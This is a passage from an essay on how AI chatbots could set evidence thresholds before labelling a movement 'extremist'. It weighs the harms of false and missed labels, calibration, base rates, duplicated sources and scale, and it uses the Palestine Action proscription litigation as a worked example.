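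Leaving out a warranted label can harm people whom the group may injure and readers who might join it unawares. The High Court's full judgment in *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (February 2026) quotes advice to the Home Secretary that Palestine Action could "use media platforms to project legitimacy and potentially radicalise people to its cause". The group had about 20,000 people on its mailing list and offered training days. Official analysts reported that its activists injured two police officers and a security guard in Bristol in 2024, and that one officer had a serious back injury from a sledgehammer. Someone who had read only that it was a protest group might have signed up without expecting violence.

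People can also disagree about whether they would suffer any harm, as the Jewish organisations on opposite sides of the Supreme Court case did. The two that supported the ban said lifting it could be a "green light" for antisemitic violence, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

Nearly all this evidence concerns bans and watchdogs' lists. Nobody seems to have measured the harm a chatbot's label does, so the nine-to-one ratio is only an illustration. But a developer can reduce the harm of a missed label without settling the ratio, by making sure the answer describes what the group did. If a false label does 9 units of harm and a missed label does 3 in a vague answer, the threshold is 0.75. If a full account of the injuries and damage reduces the harm of a missed label to 1, the threshold rises to 0.9, because readers have less need of the label.

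### The objection that the costs are political

Whoever sets the ratio decides how much a movement's reputation matters compared with the safety of people it may threaten. Critics can fairly say that this presents a political choice as arithmetic. A ratio of nine to one favours accused groups, and a developer could choose a ratio to get the answer it wanted about a particular movement.

Every model that sometimes applies labels already has a ratio between the harm of a wrong label and the harm of a missed one, even if nobody wrote it down. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that the usual way of measuring a classifier's mistakes treats both kinds as equally bad, which implies a threshold of 0.5. A model that never uses a label behaves as if missing it did no harm. The developer should publish its ratio so that critics can at least argue about it. It should also set the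 ratio for each label before considering any group, then apply it to all of them.

The choice of ratio matters only for some groups. If one person thinks wrongly applying a label is as bad as wrongly withholding it, and another thinks it is nine times as bad, they will disagree only about groups with a p between 0.5 and 0.9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and argues that this allows objective grading even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. That seems right for a quiz, but a movement that loses its bank account because a model labeled it extremist under an arbitrary threshold has a legitimate complaint. The developer therefore has to justify its threshold, and the justification will be partly political.

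### Whether to trust the model's own estimate

The threshold is useful only if p is roughly right. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed thresholds cannot guarantee a given error rate when a model is overconfident. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example in which a missed diagnosis is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. An overconfident model estimates a true probability of 40% as 23%, which is below the threshold, and misses the case. The same distortion would turn an 80% probability that a group is extremist into about 98%, and a model with a threshold of 0.9 would wrongly apply the label.

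Training can make models more responsive to a confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a target in the prompt. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and all had known answers. Extremism has no comparable answer key, so a chatbot's claim to be 95% sure about a movement deserves little weight by itself.

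### Why rarity matters

When few groups meet a definition of extremism, even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the groups it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 groups meet the definition, and a model flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 groups correctly and 49 wrongly.

| | Meet the definition | Do not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled extremist | 18 | 49 | 67 |
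| Not labelled | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 labels (27%) are right. For 90% of its labels to be correct while it still catches 18 groups, the model could make only two false ones. Its error rate on the other 980 groups would have to fall from 5% to 0.2%. Rarity may partly explain why Mattheis found extremist narratives in only ten of 30 texts that two models had flagged.

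The groups users ask about are probably not a random sample, since people tend to ask about groups that someone has already accused of extremism. Suppose 400 of 1,000 groups met the definition of extremist, and a model labeled 90% of those groups extremist and 5% of the others. It would apply 360 correct labels and 30 false ones, so 92% of its labels would be right. A developer that tests its model on well-known movements may see a similar result and release the model. A much smaller share of its labels would be right when users asked about local churches and tenants' associations, because few of those groups meet the definition.

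### Independent sources and copies

More evidence can make up for rarity. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) states the threshold rule in odds, which makes the calculation easier. The rule is to choose an answer when the odds in its favour exceed the ratio of the losses. If that ratio is 9 to 1, the odds must be better than 9 to 1.

In the example, the odds that a random group meets the definition are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The model flags 90% of groups that meet it and 5% of groups that do not, so a flag is 18 times as likely for a group that meets it. A flag therefore raises the odds to 18 to 49, which is the 27% in the table. A second flag from an equally accurate check multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 49, or 87%, which is still just below the threshold. A third would raise the probability above 99%.

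The multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning each could have given a different result when an earlier one was wrong. If the second and third sources copied the first, the figure is still 27%, however many sources the chatbot cites.

The Palestine Action case contains a chain of this kind. On 7 March 2025 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre concluded that the group had committed, prepared for and encouraged terrorism. Six days later the government's review group reached the same three conclusions, relying on the centre's assessment for each. The advice to the Home Secretary followed both documents. In June she told Parliament that "a wide range of experts" had assessed the group, and newspapers reported her statement. A chatbot that found all of these would appear to have five sources for a finding that came from one assessment.

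As the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2026) notes, Ammori did not dispute in either court that the group was "concerned in terrorism", so the appeals did not add an independent check on that finding. Her decision not to is some evidence that the finding was sound, since she had a strong reason to contest it if she thought she could win. Other evidence does not depend on the centre. The High Court judges read the group's *Underground Manual* themselves, and a Scottish court had already jailed activists for the attack in Glasgow.

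A model could reduce double counting by tracing each source back to whoever first examined the evidence. This is difficult when news articles do not name their source, and it is then safer to assume they share one.

### One answer for millions of readers

A newspaper that mislabels a group misleads its own readers, and other newspapers may get it right, but a widely used model gives roughly the same answer to everyone. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 31 models political questions, using settings that minimise random variation. Repeated answers typically agreed at a level above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Asking again is therefore unlikely to correct a wrong answer.

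A larger audience changes the threshold only if it changes the ratio between the harm from false labels and the harm from missed ones. If a million people read an answer instead of one, and both harms grow a millionfold, the threshold stays the same. But one harm may grow faster than the other. A group turned away by one landlord can usually rent from another, but it may find nowhere to meet if every landlord has looked it up on the same chatbot. That would justify a higher threshold. Missed labels could also do more harm at scale, because a violent group might recruit in many towns before anyone warned people about it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the group, and neither has been measured.

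A large audience makes research more worthwhile. Two days of a specialist's time would be too much for a single reader's question, but easily justified for an answer that a million people will see. Developers could therefore have people check the groups that users ask about most often.

Aldahoul and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment in which voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express its position. The effect was no weaker among people who followed the news. If a label had the same effect, an answer that reached a million people could change what 50,000 of them said about a group. This is a rough upper guess, since the experiment covered political issues rather than descriptions of groups. Professionals may not be much better protected. Muki and Owolabi cite research showing that analysts tend to defer to automated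 outputs even when local reports contradict them.

A chatbot's false label can also become evidence for itself when users post it online, other people repeat it, and the posts enter the training text of later models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that models reproduce errors from their training text. Hundreds of pages that came from one mistaken answer would be hard to distinguish from independent sources.

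### Evidence for each kind of statement

A model needs much less evidence to report an act than to apply a label in its own voice.

| Kind of statement | Evidence it needs | How recent |
|---|---|---|
| Documented act | A court finding, footage, the group's own admission, or two independent reports, with evidence linking the act to the group | Any age, if the answer gives the date |
| Legal status | The official list or court order, with the country and date | Checked on the day of the answer |
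| Attributed judgement | The body's own words, its criterion and any reply from the group | The latest version, checked for withdrawal or reversal |
| Named definition | Evidence for every part of the definition, at the level of the whole group | Recent enough to show that the group still meets it |
| Label in the model's own voice | All of the above, a p above the threshold, and no genuine dispute about the label | The same, with regular review |

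The fourth and fifth rows require evidence about the movement as a whole. Palestine Action described itself as a grassroots organisation with no formal structure, and people could act in its name without joining. The High Court only partly accepted this. The group raised money and ran training courses. The manual on its website linked to a list of suggested targets and asked people to film their actions for the group to publicise. Ammori said the manual was "tongue-in-cheek", but the judges thought it unmistakably invited people to cause damage, whatever its style.

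How a group responds to its members' actions also matters. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026), the Court of Appeal observed that Palestine Action had never disowned any of the three incidents officials classed as terrorism, and had praised those who took part. A movement that expels a violent member should not get the same description as one that celebrates him. A model could look for the same evidence about other movements: a current programme or set of instructions, statements by people who speak for the group, and its response to what members do. An offensive post by one local organiser would not be enough to justify a label.

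One part of the High Court's reasoning would be unsafe for a chatbot to copy. The judges refused to infer that the three terrorist incidents were exceptional, because Ammori had given them so little information about how the group planned its actions. She had lawyers and every opportunity to explain. A small religious group with a two-page website has not refused to answer anyone, so a model should not treat the lack of information about it as a sign of guilt.

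Evidence that a movement was extremist years ago doesn't establish that it still is. In an earlier ruling in the same case, the Court of Appeal said that "circumstances may change" and that a properly banned organisation may later cease to be involved in terrorism. A developer might let its models write "is extremist" only with evidence from the past two years, and otherwise require them to use the past tense and give a date. Two years is arbitrary, and a strict limit would make banned groups appear to have reformed merely because they can no longer publish openly and the evidence has stopped. For these groups, a model could give the date of the last good evidence without saying whether they are still extremist.

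### Palestine Action at each level

The Supreme Court's pending judgment could soon make some descriptions of Palestine Action out of date. The table gives one description at each level and how it would change if the court ruled against the ban.

| Level | Description | If the court ruled against the ban tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Documented act | "In 2022 its activists caused over £1 million of damage at a Thales arms factory in Glasgow. A court jailed the attackers." | No change |
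| Legal status | "Britain has banned it as a terrorist organisation since 5 July 2025, and inviting support for it is a crime. The Supreme Court is considering a challenge." | Report the ruling at once, but say that the ban is over only when the court's order takes effect |
| Attributed judgement | "In June 2026 the Court of Appeal held that it promotes violence amounting to terrorism. Its co-founder's lawyer says its aims are in line with liberal democratic values." | Add that the Supreme Court reversed the decision, and on what grounds |
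| Named definition | "Under the Terrorism Act, serious damage to property can be terrorism if it is meant to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political cause. By that definition, three of its 385 recorded actions were terrorism." | No change, unless the judges interpret the definition more narrowly |
| Own voice | "It is a terrorist organisation." | Withdraw it if the ban was the reason for using it |

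If the court upheld the ban, the model would only have to replace the sentence about the pending challenge and add the ruling, attributed to the court.

The formula helps little with the last row until someone chooses a criterion. Under the Terrorism Act, p is close to 1, because Ammori did not contest the finding. Under a definition that requires violence against people as a main aim, p is much lower. The Court of Appeal acknowledged that it is unusual to ban a group whose primary objective is damage to property. Tecca (2026), who works for the civil liberties organisation Liberty, calls the statutory threshold for terrorism "a low bar". More evidence about the Glasgow factory would not resolve this disagreement, because both sides largely accept what happened there.

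Under the earlier test for a genuine dispute, a model should therefore not use the sentence in the last row, whichever way the court rules. A developer that had allowed it because of the ban might suddenly have to reverse its models' answer, although the group had done nothing new. The second row is more urgent for users, because the ban could stay in force after a ruling against it, as it did in February 2026.
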